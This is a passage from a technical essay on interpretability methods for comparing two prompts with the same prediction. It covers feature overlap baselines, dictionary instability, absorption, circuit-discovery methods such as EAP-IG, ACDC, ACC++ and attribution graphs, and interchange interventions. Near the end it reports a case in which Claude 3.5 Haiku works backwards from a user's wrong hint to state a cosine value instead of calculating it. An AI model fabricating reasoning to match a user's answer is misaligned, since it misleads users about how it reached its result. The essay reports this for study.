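Those results cover four models, with one layer and one dictionary each, and prompts from eleven tasks. When Guo and colleagues ablated single features, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91–97% of the cases where ablation had an effect. The correlation between the feature and the answer predicted it correctly in only 17–35%. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, about a third of the top-ranked features had an effect that looking only at the last token would miss, nearly always because the feature was never active at that token. This is another reason to compare features at earlier positions.

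The gradient describes only the effect of small changes. Guo and colleagues found that it still estimated the effect well when they changed a feature by about its highest observed strength. When they changed it by five times as much, the estimate was off by more than half for most features. Ablating the features that contribute most to the difference between the prompts is therefore a useful check on whether their estimated effects are real.

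Redundancy is a problem here, as it was with the OR gates. Suppose a neuron outputs $\min(x_1 + x_2, 5)$ and two features each supply 5. The gradient is zero for both, so the effect-weighted index would leave them out, although removing them together lowers the output from 5 to 0. Researchers should therefore ablate related features together as well as individually.

The effect also depends on the prompt, because a shared feature can have the same strength on both prompts but a different gradient if later layers use it on only one of them. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the two factors separately in a simpler setting, using a linear classifier that took the features as input and classified prompts by safety. A feature's contribution to a change in the classifier's score is its weight times its change in strength. In Gemma 3 4B, features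 whose strength changed consistently when the prompt changed contributed 0.240 on average, while others with similar weights contributed 0.022. A large weight is therefore weak evidence that a feature explains a difference between two prompts. However, the classifier wasn't part of the language model, so the result doesn't show how the model's later layers use these features.

### How much overlap to expect

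An overlap of 0.33 might sound low, but it needs a baseline. Karne's study provides the best controlled one. It took 300 sentences and compared the features active at the last token across versions that differed in one or more respects. Serbian is useful here because people write it in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, so a researcher can change the script and nothing else. These are the average Jaccard indexes over all 62 layers of Gemma-3-27B:

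| What differs | Texts compared | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Latin and Cyrillic | 0.73 |
| Wording | English and an English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| Script, language and wording | English and a Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| All of these and meaning | English and an unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 |

If two sets are the same size, an index of $J$ means they share $2J/(1+J)$ of their features. So a paraphrase kept about 77% of the active features, and 23% changed with the wording alone. The study didn't match the prompts on their predictions, so some of that 23% may reflect different next tokens. The values also depend on the model. Changing the script gave 0.48 in Llama-3.1-8B, with a different type of dictionary, instead of 0.73.

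At layer 31, the average text activated about 22 of the 16,384 features. Two random sets of that size would have an expected index below 0.001, but the unrelated sentences in the last row reached 0.13 because some features are active on a great deal of text. Unrelated prompts are therefore a better baseline than random sets of features. In an extreme case, *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026) found an average index of 0.91 between tasks. Almost any two tasks would have looked alike, because only 50 of the dictionary's 4,096 features ever became active and each task's set combined many messages.

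Mei and Ma altered 1,000 prompts in six ways. At a part of each prompt that stayed the same, they measured the feature changes that recurred in a consistent direction. In all 27 dictionaries they tried, from eight models, added context and formatting had a larger effect than small edits to words or punctuation. The extra words in the Dallas prompt may therefore change more features than a small rewording would.

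Feature overlap between a text and its translation also rises as the text gets longer, Jermyn and Gurnee reported in an informal Anthropic update (*Circuits Updates*, September 2025). This could mean that the model builds up a fuller understanding of the text, or just that irrelevant features accumulate, such as ones for position. To find out, they compared the first sentences of matching English and French paragraphs, then the last sentences. The last sentences overlapped more than the first in matching paragraphs, but less in unrelated ones. If position features were behind the increase, unrelated paragraphs should have shown it too, so a fuller understanding looks like the more likely explanation. They ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

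The result can depend on which features a study includes. A forum post, *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, compared 688 short texts that expressed the same content in different forms, such as a sum in symbols and in words. "Specialist" features, which respond much more strongly to one kind of text than to others, overlapped little between forms of the same topic, with an average Jaccard index of 0.15 in GPT-2 Small and 0.18 in Gemma 2 9B. But when the post compared the strengths of all features, texts on the same topic were more alike than texts on different topics, with a cosine similarity of 0.50 against 0.14 in GPT-2 Small and 0.83 against 0.70 in Gemma. (The post gives somewhat different values elsewhere, including 0.93 and 0.80 for Gemma.) Removing a specialist feature usually left the output unchanged, altering it in only 4 of 12 maths conditions for GPT-2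 Small and 2 of 12 for Gemma, so most of the low overlap may involve features that hardly affect the output.

For the Austin pair, "The capital of the state called Texas is" can again be the control for wording. "The capital of California is" has the same sentence frame as the Texas prompt but a different answer, so it can be used to check how much overlap comes from the frame. If the Texas prompt overlapped as much with the California prompt as with the Dallas prompt, the overlap in the Austin pair would be poor evidence that the model reaches "Austin" the same way in both prompts.

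### Reading the features that differ

Researchers usually judge what a feature represents from a short label that a language model wrote after seeing the texts that activate the feature most. These labels can mislead. Karne selected features that had labels about content and were active on both the English and the Russian version of a sentence. At layer 53, these features failed to activate on an English paraphrase 7% of the time and on a Serbian translation 30% of the time. Karne then checked 60 failures by hand. The label fitted the feature's top examples at least partly in 92% of them, but the sentence contained the labelled concept in only 58%. In the other 42%, the feature responded to something that the label left out.

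A feature that seems to represent a process may just respond to a word. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) found that individual tokens or short stretches of context explained the vast majority of candidate reasoning features, and it identified no genuine ones. Suppose a feature labelled "multi-step inference" is active only on the Dallas prompt. Before treating it as evidence of a two-step route, a researcher should check whether it is also active on "The box containing the keys is", which has the word "containing" but needs no inference. If it is, the label is probably wrong.

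### Would another dictionary give the same answer?

Two sparse autoencoders can learn different features from the same model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, and counted it as shared if the two had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both their encoder and decoder weights. The autoencoders shared 42% of their features in Pythia-160M and 30% in Llama 3 8B. Many of the unmatched features were still easy to interpret, so an interpretable feature won't necessarily appear again in another training run.

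*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared features by the tokens on which they are active instead of by their directions. By that measure, 68% of the features in one dictionary had no counterpart in another trained from a different seed. Rare features inflate this figure, because two features that are rarely active will seldom be active on the same tokens.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They also match up the features but average the similarities:

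$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac1n \max_M \sum_{(i,j)\in M} \frac{|a_i \cdot b_j|}{\|a_i\|\,\|b_j\|}$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are feature directions from the two dictionaries, $n$ is the number of pairs, and $M$ is a one-to-one matching. They reached an average similarity of about 0.80 on a language model with TopK autoencoders, which allow only a fixed number of features to be active at once. This conflicts with the lower figures less than it seems to. If 60% of the features matched perfectly and 40% had a similarity of 0.5, the average would be 0.80, but only 60% would pass the 0.7 threshold. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) avoids this confusion by reporting both an average similarity and two threshold measures.

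Studies disagree about which type of autoencoder is more stable. Song and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions that include perfect reconstruction, two TopK dictionaries must be the same apart from order and scale. In their synthetic data, TopK recovered the true features with a score of 0.97, while a standard autoencoder scored 0.63. But Paulo and Belrose found TopK less stable than standard autoencoders on GPT-2. I would put more weight on the GPT-2 result, because the synthetic test used the correct dictionary size and sparsity, which nobody knows for a real language model.

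We can still compare two prompts, because both go through the same dictionary, but the overlap partly reflects how that dictionary happened to divide up the activations. To check for this, researchers can repeat the comparison with a second dictionary and see whether the Austin pair keeps its place relative to the controls. Suppose the first dictionary gives an overlap of 0.30 for the Austin pair and 0.60 for a rewording, and the second gives 0.22 and 0.50. The values have changed, but the Austin pair has about half the overlap of the rewording both times. With more dictionaries, researchers could also calculate what *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) calls feature stability, which is the probability that a feature reappears in an independent run. They could then be more cautious about differences that rest on unstable features.

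### Splitting and absorption

A dictionary can also make one variable look like several. In feature splitting, a general feature breaks into specific ones. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that becomes separate features for question marks, full stops and commas. A "Texas" feature might split into one for the state's name and another for its cities. The Austin prompts would then activate different features even if both features wrote the same vector to the residual stream.

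In absorption, the general feature remains but doesn't activate on some of the inputs it should cover. The same paper describes a feature for female names that stops activating on "Lily" once "Lily" has its own feature. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) gives a geographical example. Because India implies Asia, a dictionary may learn one feature for India and another for the rest of Asia. Dallas implies Texas in the same way, so absorption is a serious problem for the Austin pair.

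Suppose the activation at "Dallas" is $(4, 3)$, where the first coordinate represents Texas and the second represents what is specific to Dallas. The activation at "Texas" in the other prompt is $(4, 0)$.

- One dictionary has separate "Texas" and "Dallas" features, with directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Both are active on the Dallas prompt, with strengths 4 and 3. The Texas prompt activates only the first, so the Jaccard index is 1/2.
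- Another has a "Dallas" feature with direction $(0.8, 0.6)$, which reproduces $(4, 3)$ by itself with a strength of 5. The "Texas" feature is silent at "Dallas", so the index is 0.

Both dictionaries reconstruct the same activations perfectly. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) uses models of this kind to show that splitting and absorption can change individual features without changing their combined contribution. Training can even favour the second dictionary, because it penalises total strength, which is 5 for the second dictionary and 4 + 3 = 7 for the first. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes this argument and cites average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in wider and sparser dictionaries.

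A linear probe, which is a simple classifier, can detect absorption. The researcher trains it to recognise Texas from the raw activations for other Texan cities, then applies it at "Dallas". If the probe detects Texas there while the "Texas" feature is inactive, and an active "Dallas" feature points partly along the probe's direction, the "Dallas" feature has probably absorbed the "Texas" feature. Repeating the comparison with a narrower dictionary also helps, since absorption should be less common in it.

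To account for feature splitting, the researcher can group features with similar directions and add up each group's contribution, $\sum_j z_j d_j$, before comparing the prompts. The groups have to be small, because adding up every feature would reconstruct the activation and make the comparison a distance between activations again.

### Features that look alike but do different things

Grouping features by their labels would be easier, but it can combine features with different effects. In another informal update from Anthropic (*Circuits Updates*, May 2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner asked a model for the colour of grass. Two features for "green" activated on the same token, in similar middle layers. They had similar top activating examples and promoted similar words. Suppressing one of them changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other did nothing. The second feature concerned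 the numerical codes that computers use for colours. When the question was about the code for green, suppressing that feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, where only one feature in each group changed the answer when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to be that one. A score of 0 would be perfect, and random guessing would average 0.5. Given only each feature's top examples, the model scored 0.457. Adding the words that each feature promotes lowered the score to 0.446, adding the later features that it connects to instead lowered it to 0.381, and adding both lowered it to 0.355. Ten groups is a small sample, but the first score suggests that top examples alone distinguish such features little better than chance.

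Suppose the Texas prompt activates one feature labelled "Texas" and the Dallas prompt activates another. They could be two halves of a split feature, or they could have different functions, like the two features for "green". Goel and colleagues suggest comparing the later features each one connects to. Ablating each feature on its own prompt is a more direct check. If removing one makes "Austin" less likely and removing the other has no effect, they shouldn't count as the same feature.

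### What the dictionary leaves out

The difference between two prompts might lie in the sparse autoencoder's error term. The constant $b$ cancels when we subtract one prompt's activation from the other's, which leaves

$$h_A - h_B = \sum_j (z_j^A - z_j^B)\,d_j + (e_A - e_B)$$

where $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the errors. A feature comparison covers only the sum. Two prompts could have a Jaccard index of 1, with identical strengths, and still differ in their errors.

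The error's effect can be computed from the same gradient as each feature's effect, as $e \cdot \nabla m$. Suppose that on the Texas prompt the features contribute 3.0 to the logit difference and the errors contribute 0.2, while on the Dallas prompt the features contribute 1.5 and the errors 1.7. Both totals are 3.2, but on the Dallas prompt more than half of the effect comes from the errors, which the dictionary doesn't describe. That part could be the shortcut from Dallas to Austin. A study should report the error's share for each prompt next to the overlap, and try a dictionary with smaller errors if the share is large.

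Two errors can have the same effect but point in different directions, so equal shares don't show that the errors match. The researcher can compare the directions, with a reworded prompt as the baseline, but the problems of measuring distance apply here too.

The reconstruction error can also confound tests of individual features. If a researcher replaces the activation with the dictionary's reconstruction and leaves one feature out, this removes both the feature and the error, and either could account for a change in the answer. Guo and colleagues avoid this by subtracting only the feature's contribution, $z_j d_j$, from the original activation.

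## Comparing the circuits that two prompts use

Two prompts can activate the same features, but the connections between those features can differ. For example, a "Texas" feature and an "Austin" feature might be active on both Austin prompts, but on the Dallas prompt the "Austin" feature might get most of its input directly from "Dallas". Comparing circuits can show this difference because a circuit includes the connections between features, which a list of active features leaves out.

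Researchers usually extract one circuit for a whole task by averaging each connection's importance over many prompts. For the Austin pair, averaging would merge the two circuits we want to compare, so we need to extract a separate circuit for each prompt. Several methods can do this, but they need different inputs and miss different things.

### Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients

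Patching edges one at a time with their activations from a corrupted prompt is slow, because even GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of patching every edge from a few runs. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, it multiplies the change in $u$'s output by the gradient of a loss $L$ with respect to $v$'s input. The loss can be the Sacramento logit minus the Austin logit.

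The gradient can be misleading. Suppose the output is $\min(x, 5)$, where $x$ is 10 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Corrupting $x$ lowers the output by 5, but the gradient at 10 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, address this by averaging the gradient over inputs that lie between the two prompts. Their method, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), scores an edge as

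$$(z'_u - z_u)\cdot\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v L\Big(s' + \tfrac{k}{m}(s - s')\Big)$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are $u$'s outputs on them, and $m$ is the number of steps. With five steps, $x$ takes the values 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The gradient is 1 at the first two and 0 at the others, which averages 0.4. Multiplying by the change of 10 gives an effect of 4, close to the true 5. The researcher then builds a circuit from the edges with the largest absolute scores and checks that it still produces the behaviour when all other edges carry corrupted activations.

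Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, point out a remaining flaw. Suppose an activation $a$ rises from 0 to 4 in the first half of the path and then stays there, while the output responds to it only in the second half. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient, which gives 4 × 0.5 = 2. But the activation never changed while it mattered. Their version, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change in that step alone:

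$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}\,\big(a^{k+1}-a^k\big)$$

Here $M$ is the output measure and $x^k$ is the input at step $k$. The result in this example is 0. When Wu and colleagues extracted circuits from several samples of the same data, CEAP's circuits agreed with each other about as well as EAP-IG's did, and often better.

Both methods need a corrupted prompt with the same number of tokens, because they blend the two prompts token by token. The choice of corrupted prompt determines what the circuit can contain. If we replace "Dallas" with "Oakland", everything the model computes at the earlier word "capital" is the same in both runs, so edges that carry only this information score zero. The circuit omits the part of the model that represents the request for a capital, even though the answer depends on it. The circuits for the two original prompts are comparable only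 if the corruptions remove similar information, for instance by replacing "Texas" with "California" in the other prompt.

Even then, prompts with matching clean predictions can have different corrupted predictions. Suppose the logit difference is 4 on both Austin prompts but falls to −4 for California and only to −1 for Oakland. The circuits then have to account for changes of 8 and 5, and this difference alone may mean that one needs more edges than the other.

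### Pruning and tracing

ACDC, the method in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), measures effects instead of estimating them. It starts with the whole graph and works back from the output. At each edge, it substitutes the corrupted activation and removes the edge if the KL divergence from the full model's prediction rises by less than a threshold. KL divergence suits a prediction-matched pair because both circuits must reproduce nearly the same distribution, and it doesn't require a competing answer such as "Sacramento". But ACDC is slow, and like other searches that corrupt one edge at a time, it tends to keep only one of two redundant paths.

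Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, introduced ACC++, which needs only one ordinary run of the model. It relies on the way an attention head decides where to attend. The head compares the residual stream at two positions through a matrix, and a singular value decomposition splits that matrix into pairs of directions. A signal is what one earlier component wrote along one of these directions. ACC++ then works as follows:

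1. Find the components that directly raise the answer's logit.
2. For each attention head among them, estimate how much each signal contributed to its attention weight.
3. Remove signals, largest first, until the attention weight falls below a threshold.
4. Add the removed signals to the circuit as edges, and repeat for the heads that wrote them.

Every edge from these steps explains where a head attended, so a trace can show that an MLP block at "Dallas" supplied a signal, but not how the block computed it. This is a serious gap for the Dallas prompt because the step from Dallas to Texas may happen inside an MLP block.

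### Attribution graphs

The nodes of an attribution graph are features, so building one requires a trained dictionary. *Circuit Tracing*, which introduced the method, uses a cross-layer transcoder, a network that reads the input to each MLP block and predicts the output of that block and all later ones from a small number of features. Substituting the transcoder for the MLP blocks gives a replacement model. According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of reading notes on the method, the replacement model with the largest transcoder, used on its own, predicted the same top token as the original model on only 50% of prompts.

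Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes a local version, which adds the transcoder's errors back in so that the MLP outputs are exactly right for one prompt. Researchers also freeze the attention weights and normalisation scales at their values on that prompt. This makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear, and the edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ gets the weight

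$$A_{s\to t} = z_s\,\big(r_t\cdot J d_s\big)$$

where $z_s$ is the strength of $s$, $d_s$ is the direction it writes, $r_t$ is the direction $t$ reads, and $J$ is the linear map between them through the frozen attention. (A feature that writes to several layers contributes one such term for each.) The errors become error nodes, which have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. If part of the step from Dallas to Texas passes through an error node, the path simply stops there. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source tool, computes these graphs for any model with pre-trained transcoders.

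$J$ depends on the prompt, so the edge between the same two features can be strong on one prompt and weak on the other just because a head attended to different positions. The graph shows the change in edge weight but not why the head's attention changed.

| Method | Needs | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | A corrupted prompt of equal length | Anything that is the same on both prompts |
| ACDC | A corrupted prompt | The same, and redundant paths |
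| ACC++ | One run of the model | What MLP blocks compute from their inputs |
| Attribution graph | A trained dictionary | Why heads attend where they do, and whatever the errors contain |

So a circuit for the Texas prompt from one method isn't comparable with a circuit for the Dallas prompt from another.

### Node overlap and edge overlap

Node overlap is the Jaccard index of two circuits' sets of nodes, and edge overlap is the Jaccard index of their sets of edges. Node overlap can be 1 when edge overlap is 0. For example, if one circuit has the edges P→R and Q→S and the other has P→S and Q→R, they share all four nodes but no edges.

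Node overlap and edge overlap have very different chance levels. GPT-2 Small has 156 heads and MLP blocks, so two random sets of 60 would share about 23, for an overlap of 0.24. Two random sets of 500 edges would share about 8, for an overlap of 0.008. When Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for different tasks in this model, every pair had a node overlap of at least about 0.25, while edge overlaps were often between 0.05 and 0.15. The edge overlaps, though lower, may therefore be better evidence of shared parts. For variants of a task that asks for a number greater than a given one, node overlap was at least 0.6 and edge overlap was about 0.4.

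Even these baselines are too simple, because some parts appear in almost any circuit. For example, Hanna and colleagues note that the edge from the input to the first MLP block is often crucial whatever the task. They suggest weighting edges by their importance scores, much as the effect-weighted index does for features.

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* measures the overlap in both components and edges between circuits in models that rate texts. In Gemma-3-12B, the circuits for any two of the rating tasks shared about half or more of their components. In Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-3-27B, the circuits for different tasks overlapped less in their edges but still used largely the same components. The paper attributes the lower edge overlap to redundancy, because the top edges in larger models also varied when the data for a single task changed. If so, many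 of the unshared edges are alternative routes between the same components, and the low edge overlap is weak evidence about how the tasks differ.

### Token positions

ACDC and standard EAP-IG usually keep or remove each edge for the whole prompt, rather than separately at each token position. Suppose an MLP block retrieves "Texas" at the token "Dallas" on one prompt and strengthens "Austin" at the token "is" on the other. When positions are merged, the block and its edge to a later head count as shared, even though their roles differ between the two prompts.

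Merging positions also distorts the scores. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, give the example of an edge whose scores of 100 at one position and −100 at another add up to zero. An edge with a small effect at many positions can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position. On the name-completion task in GPT-2 Small, they ranked edges with and without letting scores cancel across positions, and 17.1% of the top 1% of edges differed. Rankings computed the same way on different subsets of the data differed by only 3.9%.

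PEAP scores each edge separately at each position. It also scores the connections between positions by estimating what happens when a head receives a corrupted query, key or value from one token. For a task about years, the position-aware circuits matched the model's behaviour about as well as circuits that ignore position, with orders of magnitude fewer edges.

To compare prompts of different lengths, we also have to decide which positions correspond. Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into spans, each with a role. The Austin pair could be divided into "The capital of", the place, and "is", where the place is either "Texas" or "the state containing Dallas". But this merges the longer phrase into one span, including the step from Dallas to Texas that we want to see. Matching "Texas" with "Dallas" alone keeps that step separate but leaves "the state containing" without a counterpart.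 The two alignments could give quite different overlaps for the same circuits.

### Circuit size

The Dallas circuit may be larger because it performs an extra step, and unequal sizes limit the Jaccard index for circuits as they do for features. If the Dallas circuit has 100 nodes, including all 60 nodes of the Texas circuit, the Jaccard index for nodes is only 0.6. Reporting the shared nodes as a fraction of each circuit (60/60 for Texas and 60/100 for Dallas) shows that the Dallas circuit contains all the nodes of the Texas circuit.

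Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, use a measure suited to this case. They trained transformers to predict steps in short logical proofs. Some proofs need one rule, such as the rule for "and", while others combine rules, such as those for "and" and "or". The bridge fraction is the share of a combined proof's circuit that lies outside the circuits for its separate rules:

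$$\text{bridge fraction} = \frac{\big|C\setminus\bigcup_i C_i\big|}{|C|}$$

With the Texas prompt as the simple task and the Dallas prompt as the combined one, the bridge fraction in the example above is 0.4. In one of Sheng and Fu's models, ablating all the bridge nodes lowered accuracy on the combined proofs from at least 0.975 to between 0.295 and 0.940, depending on the task, while accuracy on the single-rule proofs stayed at 0.995 or above. So the bridge nodes contributed specifically to the combined proofs, though in a few cases only slightly.

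Choosing the circuit's size is difficult for a single prompt. Wu and colleagues define unfaithfulness as the gap between the circuit's behaviour and the model's, as a share of the model's. It should fall as the circuit grows, but on one prompt it was 0.267 with 31 edges and rose to about 80 with more. They attribute such extreme values largely to dividing by a very small number, since the values tended to occur where the model's own behaviour barely changed between the clean and corrupted prompts. A study that uses the smallest circuit that passes a threshold could stop at 31 edges on this prompt without having found a stable circuit. Comparing the Austin prompts at several fixed sizes would be safer.

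### Repeated extraction

Interpreting an overlap also requires knowing how much the circuits vary when the same method is run on different samples of the same data. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) extracted circuits from repeated samples drawn with replacement and found an average Jaccard index of 0.561 between them. An overlap of 0.5 between two tasks' circuits might therefore show only that the method is unstable.

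With a single prompt, there is no dataset to resample, and running EAP-IG twice gives the same circuit apart from rounding. An overlap of 1 between those runs doesn't measure how much the circuit depends on arbitrary choices. A more informative test would be to change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as using Fresno instead of Oakland in the corrupted prompt, and see how much the Dallas circuit changes.

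*Judge Circuits* split one task's data in half, found a circuit on each half, and used the overlap between the two circuits as a baseline. On Gemma-3-12B, this baseline was at least as high as the overlap between circuits for different tasks. When instructions were reworded, the new circuits' overlap with the originals was close to the baseline, unless the rewording renamed the prompt's field labels. Much of the difference between circuits for reworded prompts could therefore be noise.

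Overlap between repeated extractions also needs a chance baseline. When Sheng and Fu extracted circuits from the same model twice, the top ten groups of connections overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80. In one of the models, random selections of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77, probably because there were few groups to choose from, so the high overlap there is only weak evidence that extraction is stable.

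Sheng and Fu also found that an arbitrary rule for breaking ties could create most of an overlap. They compared an ordinary version of their model with one trained so that 75% of its weights were forced to zero. For each proof they extracted three kinds of circuit: a compact one, a broader one that included the surrounding connections, and one with a fixed limit on the loss. On correctly solved proofs, the top ten groups of connections overlapped by 0.163, compared with 0.155 for a random baseline. The top ten attention heads overlapped by 0.666, which suggests that the two models used the same heads but connected them differently.

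However, many heads had equal scores, and the ranking listed tied heads in numerical order, so both models' top tens could include the same low-numbered heads just because of that order. When Sheng and Fu chose at random among tied heads, the overlap fell from 0.666 to 0.028. In a separate analysis without ties, it was about 0.006, close to chance. These results don't support the claim, in one version of the abstract of *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, that the set of heads is stable. The study compared models rather than prompts, but tied scores would cause the same problem for the Austin pair.

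### Families of circuits in the name-completion task

Franco and colleagues applied ACC++ to 3,000 name-completion prompts and traced a separate circuit for each prompt the model answered correctly. The prompts had 15 wordings, each with two orders of the names, so the answer is the first name in some prompts ("While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to") and the second in others ("Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to").

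Grouping the circuits by Jaccard distance revealed recurring families instead of one circuit for the task. The families differed between models. GPT-2 Small's circuits split mainly by the order of the names, and Pythia-160M's mainly by the wording. Gemma-2 2B's circuits were only weakly related to either, and circuits for the same template differed from each other nearly as much as circuits in general. The groups were clearest when the comparison included the direction of each signal, and weaker when it used only nodes or edges.

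In GPT-2 Small, head 9 in layer 9 copied the name in both orders, but the signals it received pointed in broadly opposite directions. The traces also explain this difference, because they show that the head found the name in different ways. When the answer was the second name, four earlier heads marked "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and another head wrote a matching signal at the last token. Head 9 attended to "Kelly" because the two signals matched. When the answer was the first name, that marking did not help, and the model used more general information about repeated structure.

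Comparing nodes can also exaggerate a difference, because in other cases different heads carried much the same signal. The signals entering head 2 in layer 3 on one order closely matched those entering head 7 in layer 4 on the other.

Prompts in separate families don't always use different mechanisms. In Pythia-160M, prompts with "working at the" and "commuting to the" fell into different families, but many of the same heads received similar signals on both. The descriptions of the signals are also uncertain, because a language model wrote them. Only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small and 31% in Gemma-2 2B had a description that fit their strongest examples reliably better than it fit random text. The prompts also had different answers, so the families don't directly test pairs with the same prediction.

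### Do different templates activate different circuits?

Wu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with CEAP. They extracted a circuit in GPT-2 Small for each of 1,000 prompts that required a verb to agree with its subject, such as "The book on the table". The prompts' templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. They also found differences between templates on two other tasks and in Pythia-160M. They conclude that rephrasing a prompt changes its circuit because different templates activate different circuits in the model.

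*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* casts doubt on whether a single circuit can explain a whole task, since the number of possible templates is unlimited. The abstract of the ICML version calls finding such a circuit impossible, whereas the preprint's abstract says only that it may be challenging.

The weaker claim fits the evidence better. Random noise is unlikely to explain the consistent groups, but the search could still be consistently keeping one of two redundant paths for one template and the other path for another. Low overlap isn't enough to establish separate mechanisms, as was also true of the copying circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied.

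Wu and colleagues also tested whether sparse models, whose weights are mostly zero, reuse one circuit across templates. Overlap between templates rose as the models became sparser. But for one task, overlap with other tasks rose to a comparable level, so the increase may only reflect that the models had fewer components to choose from. A study of the Austin pair could run the same check by including an unrelated prompt, such as "The opposite of hot is".

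### Two cases from Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph to find two routes for the Dallas prompt, one through "Texas" and one more direct. A graph for the Texas prompt would let us compare how much each source contributes. Suppose the input to a "say Austin" feature on the Dallas prompt is 4 from "Texas", 3 from "say a capital", 2 directly from "Dallas" and 1 from error nodes, so the direct path supplies a fifth of the input. If the input on the Texas prompt is 6 from "Texas", 3 from "say a capital" and 1 from error nodes, the two prompts share most of the last step.

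That direct path could be an artefact of the transcoder. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a toy model with a known circuit for computing logical functions. The transcoder can turn a circuit with several steps into a sum of one-step circuits that gives the same output. Training encourages this because it penalises active features, and one early feature that writes directly to later layers can replace a chain of several. The paper also offers preliminary evidence from real language models, where cross-layer and single-layer transcoders sometimes gave sharply different circuits for the same behaviour.

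A transcoder that skips steps would leave the "Texas" step out of the graph, not add a false one. The two-step route is therefore fairly credible, especially since Lindsey and colleagues could also change the answer by manipulating the "Texas" step. The shortcut is less certain, because a skipped step would also appear as a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin". Comparing the graph with one from single-layer transcoders would be a useful check.

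Lindsey and colleagues' other case involves arithmetic. A user asks the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down. Without a hint, the model states a value for the cosine, but the graph shows no sign of a calculation, which suggests a guess. When the user adds that they worked it out by hand and got 4, the model gives the cosine as 0.8. The graph traces this value to the 4 in the hint and to the coming multiplication by 5. The model has apparently worked backwards, since 4/5 is 0.8. (The cosine is actually about 0.76, so the correct final answer is 3.)

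In a related example, the model has to find the square root of 0.64, which is also 0.8, and the graph shows it using the square root of 64. This prompt and the hinted cosine prompt are close to a prediction-matched pair, at least for the number itself. The path to the result starts from the number in the question for the square root and from the user's answer for the cosine, so the graphs differ in where the result comes from as well as in which features are active.

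The graphs are better evidence for the paths they contain than for the absence of others. The model might have estimated the cosine in a way that the transcoder doesn't capture, and the calculation would then be hidden in the error nodes. The graph for the hinted answer shows that information about the 4 reached the position where the model writes the cosine, but because attention is frozen, it doesn't show why the attention heads moved it there.

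## Testing by intervention whether two prompts share machinery

An interchange intervention, which copies an activation from one run into another, is normally informative because the output can either change or stay the same. When two prompts have the same prediction, there is no change to look for. Suppose a researcher copies the residual stream at "is" in a late layer from the Texas prompt's run into the same place in the Dallas prompt's run. The model still answers "Austin". This would happen if the two prompts shared all their machinery, but also if they shared none, because a late state already carries the answer, which is "Austin" on both prompts.

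### A donor prompt with another answer

The researcher can avoid this problem by taking the activation from a third prompt, the donor, whose answer is different. "The capital of the state containing Oakland is" should make the model represent California and answer "Sacramento". The researcher copies the representation of California into the Texas run and, separately, into the Dallas run. If both answers change to "Sacramento", the model can use the state to find the capital in both prompts. If the Texas answer changes but the Dallas answer is still "Austin", the model probably reached the Dallas answer by a route that bypasses the state, such as a memorised link from Dallas to Austin.

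The researcher has to decide how much of the donor's activation to copy. The whole vector at "Oakland" represents the city as well as the state, so it could also trigger a memorised link from Oakland to Sacramento. The Dallas prompt would then move to "Sacramento" whichever route it used. To test the state alone, the researcher can replace only the part of the vector that represents it. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that together represent the state, the edited vector is

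$$h' = h - UU^\top h + UU^\top h_{\text{donor}}$$

This puts California in place of Texas but leaves the information about Dallas alone.

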